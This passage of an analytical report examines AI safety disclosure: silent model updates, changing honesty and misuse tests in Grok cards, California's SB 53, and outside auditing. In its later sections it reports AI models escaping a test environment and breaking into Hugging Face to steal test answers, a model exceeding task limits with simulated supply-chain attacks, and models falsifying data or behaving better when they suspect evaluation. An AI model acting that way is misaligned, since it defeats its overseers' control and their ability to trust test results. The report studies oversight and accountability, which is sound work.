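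The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules and chooses which cases to write about, so its log is better for finding particular edits than for estimating how common edits are. Copying documents automatically would avoid that selection. Open Terms Archive has tracked 56 policy documents from 12 generative AI services since November 2025, checking them twice a day. If someone had done the same for safety frameworks in early 2025, the record would show what day Meta replaced its file.

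## System cards: linking test results to the model being served

AI companies can change a model without changing its name, much as Meta changed its framework without changing the version number. A customer who sends the same question to the same model name in March and in June may get answers from two different systems. A university group that reruns a developer's safety test may therefore be testing a later model than the one described in the system card.

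### What a model name refers to

Businesses usually reach a model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Each request includes a model name. Some names always refer to the same snapshot, or fixed version. Others are aliases, which the developer can move to a newer version at any time. DeepSeek has offered the alias "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and over nineteen months it used the name for ten documented releases. Someone who repeated a 2024 test of "deepseek-chat" at the end of 2025 would have been testing a different model.

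A snapshot fixes the model but not the software around it. The answer a user sees also depends on the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request), on filters that block dangerous requests or answers, and on routing, which selects the model that handles each request. A developer can change any of these without changing the model's name. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that adding the company's refusal policy to the system prompt greatly reduced how often Grok 4 answered harmful requests. If someone removed that policy from the prompt, the published refusal rates would no longer describe the product, even though the snapshot was the same.

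xAI had released Grok 4 that July without a safety report, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The card is dated 20 August and covers the version customers had by then, so it doesn't show how the July version behaved.

### The Silent Updates scorecard

Sophia Abraham and Ben Bucknall call such a change a silent update if it materially affects what users see and the company does not disclose it. In *Silent Updates* (August 2026), they scored nine developers that sell access to their own models, using 29 questions worth a total of 37 points. The mean score was 16.4 (44%), and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

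| What the developer provides | Developers (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Model names with a date or version | 9 |
| Safety figures | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Documented snapshots that customers can choose | 5 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way to trace a reply from the API to the evaluation of the snapshot that produced it | 0 |

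OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but the API offers snapshots with names like "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and OpenAI did not publish which of these it had tested. Anthropic is the only developer that names the snapshot, but it only partly meets the criterion because some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions. Chatbots are even harder to trace, because none of the seven developers that run one discloses which snapshot it uses.

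Even when a card names a snapshot, outsiders have to take the developer's word that the API is serving it, though this isn't technically necessary. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each one with a hash that testers can record and check later. The check works only if Replicate reports the hash honestly.

Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven hosts, including Replicate, on four separate criteria, and six of the hosts met three. The same model can behave differently on different hosts. For example, Microsoft's Azure by default gives GPT-5 models a content filter that OpenAI's own API does not have.

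One author scored the companies, and the other checked whether the evidence supported each score. The second author did not score the companies independently, so a different rater might give somewhat different totals. The zero in the last row of the table is more reliable, because the researchers searched specifically for a counterexample and found none. However, they could see only what companies make public, and some developers may well keep these links in their internal records.

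A developer can score well and still restrict outside testing of its models. Cohere came second with 22 points, but its terms of use ban benchmarking. Five other developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, ban uses that compete with their products, and the wording is broad enough that it might cover benchmarking too.

### Which changes to disclose

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for disclosure:

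| What happens | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| The model gains a dangerous capability, or its scores on fixed capability or refusal tests move past a threshold | Run the full evaluation again |
| Its answers to a large fixed set of prompts drift past a threshold | Update the documentation |
| The developer changes a system prompt, filter, routing rule or similar part | Log the change publicly within a set time |

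They offer their thresholds only as illustrations and acknowledge that a developer could keep its model's behavior steady on the fixed prompts while it changed on others. Changing the fixed prompts regularly, or letting trusted outsiders keep some secret, would make this harder.

The duty to log changes would probably be the easiest to enforce, because it depends on what the developer did, not on a disputed measurement. Developers may object that details of their filters would help attackers, but an entry could be as short as "12 May: changed the filter for biology requests". A group that reran a safety test in June and got a worse result would then know one possible reason.

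OpenAI uses a web page, the Safety Evaluations Hub, to share safety figures after a model's launch, as Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. These later figures are welcome, but they would also need to be linked to a model snapshot.

### One honesty test in five Grok cards

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has reported results from some form of the MASK honesty test in card after card. In MASK, testers put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie and record its answer. They ask about the same subject in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes, then compare the two. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

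| Card | Version of the test | Dishonesty rate | Older model shown for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | MASK, 1,000 questions | 43% | none |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | MASK, 1,000 questions | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | Grok 4: 43% |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | "modified" MASK | 27% | Grok 4: 43% |
| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% | none |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% | Grok 4.5: 0.67% |

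Grok's reported rate of lying fell almost to zero within a year. Some of that drop may be real, but the test changed twice during that period.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) says that honesty training "drops the rate at which Grok 4.1 lies", although its table shows a higher rate than for Grok 4. Both can be true if xAI meant that Grok 4.1 lied even more before the training, but it published no figure for that. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reported the rise, which anyone could see because xAI had used the same test for both models and printed the results side by side.

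None of the five cards gives a margin of error for this test. With 1,000 questions, a rate of 49% is uncertain by about three percentage points either way. The rise from 43% to 49% is unlikely to be chance, but the rise to 46% could be. That margin also makes 49% too close to the 50% limit then in xAI's framework to show which side of it the model was on. Missing margins are common in AI research. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

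xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports results on a modified version of MASK but does not explain the modification. It gives Grok 4's rate as 43%, the same as on the original test, so either the modification made almost no difference to Grok 4 or xAI reused the old figure. The table also omits Grok 4.1, whose rate was 49%. The omission made the new model's improvement look smaller, but it also hid that Grok 4.1 had done worse than Grok 4.

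The largest drop came with SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), which is dated 14 July, six days after Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the model's launch. The new version of the test no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This change is reasonable, because playing a role isn't lying. But the rate fell to a fortieth of Grok 4.20's, and SpaceXAI did not report an older model's score under the new rule or Grok 4.5's under the old one. If it had kept Grok 4.20's answers, it could have regraded them without running the model again. Without either score, outsiders cannot tell how much of the drop came from the model and how much from the grading.

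Grok 4.6 lied nearly three times as often as Grok 4.5 on the same test. SpaceXAI did not say how many questions it used. Grok 4.5's rate of 0.67% could not have come from a single run of the original 1,000 questions, since six lies would be 0.6% and seven would be 0.7%. The smallest single set that fits both results has 893 questions, with 6 lies for Grok 4.5 and 17 for Grok 4.6. If the set was that size and the models were equally honest, a gap this wide would appear only about 3% of the time.

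### Tests that disappeared

Two other tests disappeared from the Grok cards after a bad result. AgentHarm tests whether a model will carry out openly malicious tasks, such as fraud, and AgentDojo measures how often attackers can hijack a model with prompt injection.

| Model | Harmful tasks accepted (AgentHarm) | Successful hijackings (AgentDojo) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 14% | 2% |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 14% | 5% |
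| Grok 4.20 | 30% | 33% |
| Grok 4.5 | not reported | not reported |
| Grok 4.6 | not reported | not reported |

In April, xAI published Grok 4.20's results without the earlier models' scores. It wrote that the model "refuses most requests" on AgentHarm, the same words it had used about Grok 4.1, which are true of both 14% and 30%. Three months later, SpaceXAI left out both tests without giving a reason. It had redesigned the whole card and added other misuse tests, so it may not have been trying to hide anything, but the effect on readers is the same as when the invented developer dropped its worst category.

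OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) explains its changes better. In its Cyber Range test, a model tries to break into a simulated network. The card lists three changes since the GPT-5 card: OpenAI now reports each scenario separately, marks each as passed or failed over 16 attempts, and has added four scenarios. It also gives older models' results under the new scoring. GPT-5 failed all four of the older scenarios with published results, and the new model passed all four. The card gives no results for older models on the added scenarios, so the new model's passes on those don't measure progress.

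The same card had tests of malware requests, prompt injection, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards) and harmful images. None of these appears in the corresponding chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published less than three months later. OpenAI did say that it was showing only a subset of its tests for forbidden content. The malware test could no longer measure progress, since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had refused every request in it, but it could still have shown whether a later model got worse. Developers could keep reporting such tests in a short appendix with very little effort.

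### Two corrections

While testing Grok 4.1, xAI found that its earlier cards had mistakenly reported refusal results for English requests only. The full test contains several thousand harmful requests in six languages. xAI disclosed the mistake in the new card and warned that the old and new results were not comparable. Grok 4 had answered 0% of the requests, while Grok 4.1 answered 7% with reasoning and 5% without.

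No outsider could have found the error, because the requests are private and 0% was believable. xAI therefore helped readers by publishing the correction, but it left out Grok 4's results in the other five languages. Without them, readers cannot tell whether Grok 4.1 was worse or Grok 4 had been just as weak in, say, Arabic.

SpaceXAI was less open in August 2026. Five days after the date on its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), it issued a revision whose changelog includes the line "Corrected eval results on HackerBench v0.2, Self-harm, MASK, LAB". The company did not print the old figures in the revision or explain what had been wrong. A reader who did not save the original file cannot tell whether the dishonesty rate of 1.90% replaced a higher or a lower figure.

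### When outsiders run the test

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. After o3's public release in April 2025, Epoch AI, the research group that created the test, measured about 10%. There were several innocent explanations for the gap. OpenAI may have given the model more computing time or better software tools, the two tests used different selections of problems, and the released o3 was not the same model as the one announced. Much of the argument over the two scores could have been avoided if OpenAI had published a snapshot and its settings with the first score.

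Test results can disagree even when everyone tests the same version. OpenAI gave the final, fixed version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills. OpenAI's own tests had shown a large improvement over earlier models, but Irregular found the model no better than GPT-5, and perhaps slightly worse. It solved 26 of Irregular's 41 challenges, compared with 29 for GPT-5. OpenAI pointed out that Irregular had not made full use of compaction, a technique that lets the model keep working on tasks too long for its working memory. That explanation is plausible, and because the version was fixed, readers can at least rule out a change in the model as the cause.

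METR also tested that version and estimated that it could complete half of tasks that take a person 162 minutes, though the true figure could be anywhere from 75 to 350 minutes. For GPT-5, the estimate was 135 minutes, with a range of 65 to 270, so the two models may have been equally capable.

Outsiders can more easily check models that anyone can download, since they can keep a copy that never changes. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) attacked four generations of Google's Gemma models with the same software, which evolves new jailbreaks against each model. Another AI model judged the answers. At first, Mitra counted an attack as successful if the attacked model did not refuse. In November 2026, Mitra corrected the paper to require that the answer also be harmful, and published the success rates under both definitions.

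| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not refuse | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| Did not refuse, and the answer was harmful | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |

If a developer had published the 45.5% for Gemma 2, then switched to the stricter definition and published the 33.7% for Gemma 3, Gemma 3 would have seemed safer, even though it did worse than Gemma 2 on both measures. Publishing both rows lets readers avoid this mistake.

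Mitra ran the attacks only three times on each model, too few for any difference to reach statistical significance, and withdrew an earlier claim of significance that came from a software error. When a larger judge model rechecked 46 answers that the first judge had labeled harmful, it labeled only 34 of them harmful. Still, Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested whether Astra would stay within the limits of a task. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the model went beyond those limits in a minority of cases, even when the instructions stated them explicitly, and its actions included simulated attacks on the supply chain through which software reaches its users. Astra may still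 be safer than Sol, but customers deciding what to let Astra do also need to know how often it oversteps.

### Models that suspect a test

Futurum Group also describes a test of Astra by Apollo Research, which examines models for deception. Astra falsified data much less often than Sol, but its reasoning mentioned being evaluated substantially more often. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, Astra's lower falsification rate may not hold in ordinary use.

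Suppose the invented developer's model never complies with a harmful request that it identifies as a possible test, and complies with 4% of other harmful requests. The next model has the same two compliance rates but is better at recognising tests.

| | This year's model | Next year's model |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that it suspects are a test | 200 | 300 |
| Complied with | 0 | 0 |
| Requests that it does not suspect | 200 | 100 |
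| Complied with | 8 (4%) | 4 (4%) |
| Published result | 8 of 400 (2%) | 4 of 400 (1%) |

The published rate halves to 1%, but both models still give harmful answers to 4% of customer requests that don't look like tests. The developer has done nothing dishonest. An outsider who reran the 400 requests on the right snapshot would get the same 1%, and the developer's stored records would confirm it.

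Developers now report this problem themselves. OpenAI lists awareness of being tested as one limitation of its alignment results for Astra. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned the possibility of a test significantly more often than the company's earlier models. xAI found such remarks in 9% of its alignment tests of Grok 4.20, about the same as for the two previous models. It also warned that a model may suspect it is being tested without saying so.

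A developer could publish separate failure rates for runs in which the model mentioned a test and runs in which it did not. A large difference would suggest that the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, but it wouldn't prove this, because the scenarios that arouse suspicion may also be the most extreme. The split would also miss any suspicion the model leaves out of its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol was.

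Results from real use would help more, because a model is less likely to respond to ordinary requests as if they were tests. OpenAI now runs automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with tools. It could publish how often the same version of that monitor raised serious flags on similar tasks in tests and in real use. Readers could then see whether the model behaves worse outside the tests.

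## California's SB 53: when a safety report can be false in law

Developers choose most of what goes into a system card, including whether to repeat a test that their last model did badly on. Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has made a small part of the contents compulsory for the largest companies. They can be fined for making a false statement about the most serious dangers.

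*California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. It deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

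### What developers must publish and file

| Document | When the company must produce it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Review at least once a year | Public |
| Changed framework, with a justification | Within 30 days of a material modification | Public |
| Report on a new or substantially modified model | By the time of release | Public |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Office of Emergency Services |
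| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | Office of Emergency Services |

The Office of Emergency Services is the state agency that coordinates disaster response. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The release report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else the company did to follow its framework. A system card can serve as this report. Because the law requires only summaries, the invented developer could report 12 of 400 one year and 4 of 320 the next without giving figures for each category.

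Companies also have some say over when they owe a new report, because each company's framework sets out how it decides that a model is "substantially modified". In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. Gallagher reports that the update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google said that Deep Think was running on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done more safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which would mean people used that model for a week before Google published a report on it. She was judging Google against its own framework rather than SB 53, but the same dispute could arise under the law.

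A company that changes its framework must give a justification, but it doesn't have to list the changes or keep the old version online. (In Zhu's study, developers' explanations failed to clearly announce nearly two-thirds of material changes.)

Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could later read what was withheld. But SB 53 does not require companies to keep the test records, such as the model's answers and how the company graded them. If a published figure was wrong, the unredacted text may only repeat the error.

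### What counts as a false statement

SB 53 forbids AI developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts any statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that breaks the ban faces no fine under this law.

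A true statement can still be misleading. Suppose the invented developer dropped the category of requests for help with biological weapons. It could truthfully write that its compliance rate had fallen from 3.0% to 1.25%, but a court might well find this misleading, and the developer would struggle to show good faith if its staff knew why the rate had fallen. If the category was self-harm, the ban probably wouldn't apply to the same sentence, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include that kind of harm.

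A large developer also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, and the good-faith exception does not apply to that violation. California has therefore made these frameworks enforceable, although developers still write them.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public argument over the law began within weeks. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule this out. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project then accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

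The missing safeguards were meant to protect against a misaligned model inside OpenAI, such as one that sabotages research or hides what it can do. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but only after the fact. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to meet the company's own standard for in-house risks. The argument was mainly about whether the framework required more than this monitoring for this model.

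OpenAI thought it did not, because GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Three passages in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are relevant here.

| Passage | What it contains | Whose reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for a model rated High for cybersecurity | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment | The Midas Project's, because there is no condition |
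| Description of the risk from such a model | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that gets round OpenAI's controls could stop the company from managing other risks | OpenAI's, because this danger needs both abilities |
| Response to long-range autonomy | A report on misalignment safeguards if the model is also High or Critical in any category | OpenAI's, because it links the two abilities |

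OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require the safeguards only when a model had both abilities, and it promised to make this clearer in later versions.

The Midas Project's reading is more natural. The words "in conjunction with" appear in OpenAI's explanation of the danger, and the rule beside it has no such condition. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, also thought the documents were clear, though Encode sponsored SB 53 and so was not neutral. The best evidence that the text was at least somewhat unclear is from April 2025, ten months before anyone had a reason to argue about it. AI Lab Watch wrote that a High rating for cybersecurity would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

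The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Since then, no regulator or court appears to have decided who was right.

### A claim that no test could refute

If OpenAI's reading is correct, the dispute depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and its staff's judgement that the model had not shown it. But OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had neither a robust test nor a threshold for this ability.

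The card's own evidence is mixed. In simulated attacks on computer networks, the model made steady progress through many steps, which OpenAI took to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that it was still getting new results on hard tasks after tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks.

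Suppose an outsider had shown that the model could work alone for 30 hours and complete an attack. Under The Midas Project's reading, this would change nothing, because OpenAI was already required to have the safeguards. Under OpenAI's reading, it would matter only if 30 hours was long enough to count, and OpenAI had not set a minimum. As long as OpenAI could rely on its own reading, no test result could clearly show that its claim of compliance was false. The ambiguity would also let OpenAI argue in court that it believed its interpretation in good faith.

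OpenAI could have written either version of the rule so that someone could show it had broken it:

- *No more than 100 of our staff will use a model rated High for cybersecurity until we can monitor it in real time and stop it.*
- *The same rule applies, but only to a model that completes at least half of a named set of tasks that take a skilled person eight hours.*

The second rule is weaker, but an outsider with the test results and staff numbers could check both.

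### After the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, as saying that the model behind the attack "clearly has long-range autonomy". OpenAI could hardly use its February defence for these models, though the attack doesn't show that the older GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability.

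Critics also asked whether the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development until it has specified strong enough safeguards. A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought the attack met the plain meaning of the threshold, but he accepted that "all severity levels" might require more serious flaws than the models had used. A model can also reach Critical by carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal, though what counts as new is open to dispute. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating and said it was conducting a review.

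OpenAI did rate GPT-6 Astra Critical, and for that model it introduced monitoring that also covers training and evaluation and can lead staff to interrupt high-risk activity. This is much closer to what OpenAI's critics wanted in February.

SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by very large losses. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack might fit this fourth category, but lawyers could argue over nearly every part of the definition. Legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to a California Assembly analysis.

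The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a subpoena served in late September. The state sued in mid-November, and the title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days.

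The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight, yet for weeks ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. In an August letter, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other state attorneys general had similarly written that OpenAI failed to confirm that its test environment was "secure and isolated", as it had claimed.

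OpenAI may yet show that these allegations are wrong, but they are much easier to settle than the February dispute. Logs should record who was monitoring the agents, when the alarms went off and what anyone did about them, and those records can refute a claim of "constant oversight".

### Consumer-protection law

Companies could be liable for false safety claims long before SB 53. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and states have similar laws. These laws can cover subjects that SB 53 leaves out, such as bad medical advice or harm to children, and the government generally does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive. AP's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* reported that Florida alleged deception when it sued OpenAI in June 2026, claiming that the company had concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed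 internal warnings.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating several developers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) reports that an official told ABC News the inquiry concerned possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers. The agency also planned to ask METR for information. In mid-October, Axios reported that the FTC had issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic.

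The FTC has not publicly named any safety statement that it thinks is false, and an investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing. But the FTC can demand internal documents, so it can compare a published figure with the company's own records, which readers of a system card cannot do. It is less well suited to catching omissions. If a developer stops publishing a test and makes no claim about it, the FTC would have to show that the omission misled people.

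### Which reports stay private

In California, anyone can compare a company's frameworks and release reports from year to year if somebody has saved the old ones. The quarterly summaries of in-house risk and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly account of the incidents it has reviewed, but with combined figures and no company names. If the account shows five incidents one year and three the next, readers won't know whether one company became safer or another stopped reporting.

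The agency itself could compare a company's summaries over time. SB 53 requires it to review incident reports, but does not explicitly require it to review these summaries or give it a power to inspect the tests behind them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, describe the law as trusting companies to manage their risks while government bodies verify what they say. They conclude that California will need to become better at evaluating AI and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. (Some of the people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.)

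A developer's staff may be better placed than the state to notice a false report. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they tell the Attorney General about a violation or a serious danger. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on its response. Legislators removed contractors from this protection, although a contractor who runs or grades tests may know as well as an employee whether a published result is true.

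New York's RAISE Act also requires companies to publish frameworks and follow them. As amended, it gives them 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Singer and colleagues write that California's law has inspired a similar one in Illinois.

The European Union relies more on private reports. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its Code of Practice give their full frameworks, and a detailed report on each model that could pose large-scale risks, to the AI Office, which regulates these models. They must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with a changelog explaining how and why each report changed. They have to publish only summaries, and only where needed to assess or reduce the risks.

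| | California | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public, with permitted redactions | Full text to the AI Office, at most a summary to the public |
| Report on a released model | Public summary of risk assessments | Detailed report to the AI Office, at most a summary to the public |
| Explanation of changes to a framework | Why it changed | How and why it changed |
| Who can best compare two years | Anyone who saved the public documents | The AI Office |

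The hypothetical developer's missing category would be easier to find in the EU, if the AI Office looked, because the office should have enough detail to notice that a test had been dropped. In California, thousands of people could read the published summary, but it might not contain enough detail for them to notice.

### Does liability make companies write less?

A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk, since saying nothing is safer. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gives this argument some support, because OpenAI's open admission that its monitoring fell short made it easier for The Midas Project to accuse it. A cautious lawyer might advise the next developer to leave out such an admission, or to write a framework too vague to violate.

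Anthropic may already have responded to the law in this way. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published for legal purposes shortly before SB 53 took effect, is much thinner than its voluntary policy, Gallagher writes. The legal document defines levels of risk but does not commit Anthropic to particular safeguards at each one. The public has not lost any information, because Anthropic still publishes the fuller policy, and a false statement about catastrophic risk in either document could break the law. But the state would find it harder to fine Anthropic for breaking a promise made only in the voluntary policy.

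Companies cannot avoid the subject entirely, since they have to summarise their risk assessments and results at each release. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing the law, added the good-faith exception and made assessments of in-house risk confidential, which should make it easier for companies to be frank with the state.

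The fine is also small for companies of this size. Gallagher puts Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion, or about $1 million every half-hour. A fine that low will do little to deter a company from lying, but it also gives the company little reason to stay silent. Bad publicity and lawsuits under other laws probably matter more.

The evidence from emissions reports is mixed. Companies' climate targets disappeared more often in countries where environmental disclosure was compulsory, but American companies corrected far more of their old emissions figures once they expected a regulator to take an interest. Legal pressure seems more likely to improve a report when the company must account for a particular figure or promise than when it can stop mentioning it.

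California could discourage companies from staying silent by requiring counts for each category of test, including those a company has dropped. It could also reduce the penalty for any shortfall a company discloses before anyone else raises it. OpenAI's admission about its monitoring would then have lowered its legal risk.

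## Outside auditors: who pays them and what they may see

California can fine an AI developer for a false safety report, but someone has to discover that it is false. An outside auditor with access to the company's records could do this. But companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A field experiment in India measured the effect of this conflict of interest.

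### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An audit firm visits three times a year, measures the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. The plant picks and pays the firm, although the rules are strict on paper. Auditors who file inaccurate reports can lose their certification, and no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

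In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups for the 2009 and 2010 audits. In one group, 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors. The other 233 had a new system:

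- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, arriving unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the rest earned 40,000 or 35,000.

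Late in the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to some of the plants that hired their own auditors. The clearest results are for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, which have a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The table gives the share of readings between 75% and 100% of that limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plant hires the auditor | 73% | 19% |
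| New system | 39% | 14% |

Where plants hired the auditor, the auditors reported 7% of particulate readings over the limit, while the engineers found 59% over it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the engineers' did not. If the cluster had come from plants spending just enough on filters to comply, it would have appeared in both sets of readings. The engineers also found more plants that were far cleaner than the limit, probably because writing down a typical passing figure was cheaper for an auditor than measuring a very low one.

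Across all the pollutants, auditors hired by the plant falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from recruiting better auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could have been due to chance. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, while the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The size of the average fall is less certain, since it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings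 reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

The experiment cannot show which part of the new system was responsible for the results, because every plant in the treatment group got all the parts and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The parts may also depend on one another. A generous fee achieves little if the plant can still bribe the auditor and nobody rechecks the auditor's work, and assigning auditors at random doesn't help much if the fee won't cover the measurements. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, which is some evidence that it had an effect. But this compares one year with the next, and the bonus was not randomly assigned.

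### Could AI audits work the same way?

Safety frameworks set limits on model behavior, such as the maximum dishonesty rate of 50% that xAI once adopted. An auditor whose next contract depended on the developer would have a reason to conclude that a model was just under the limit.

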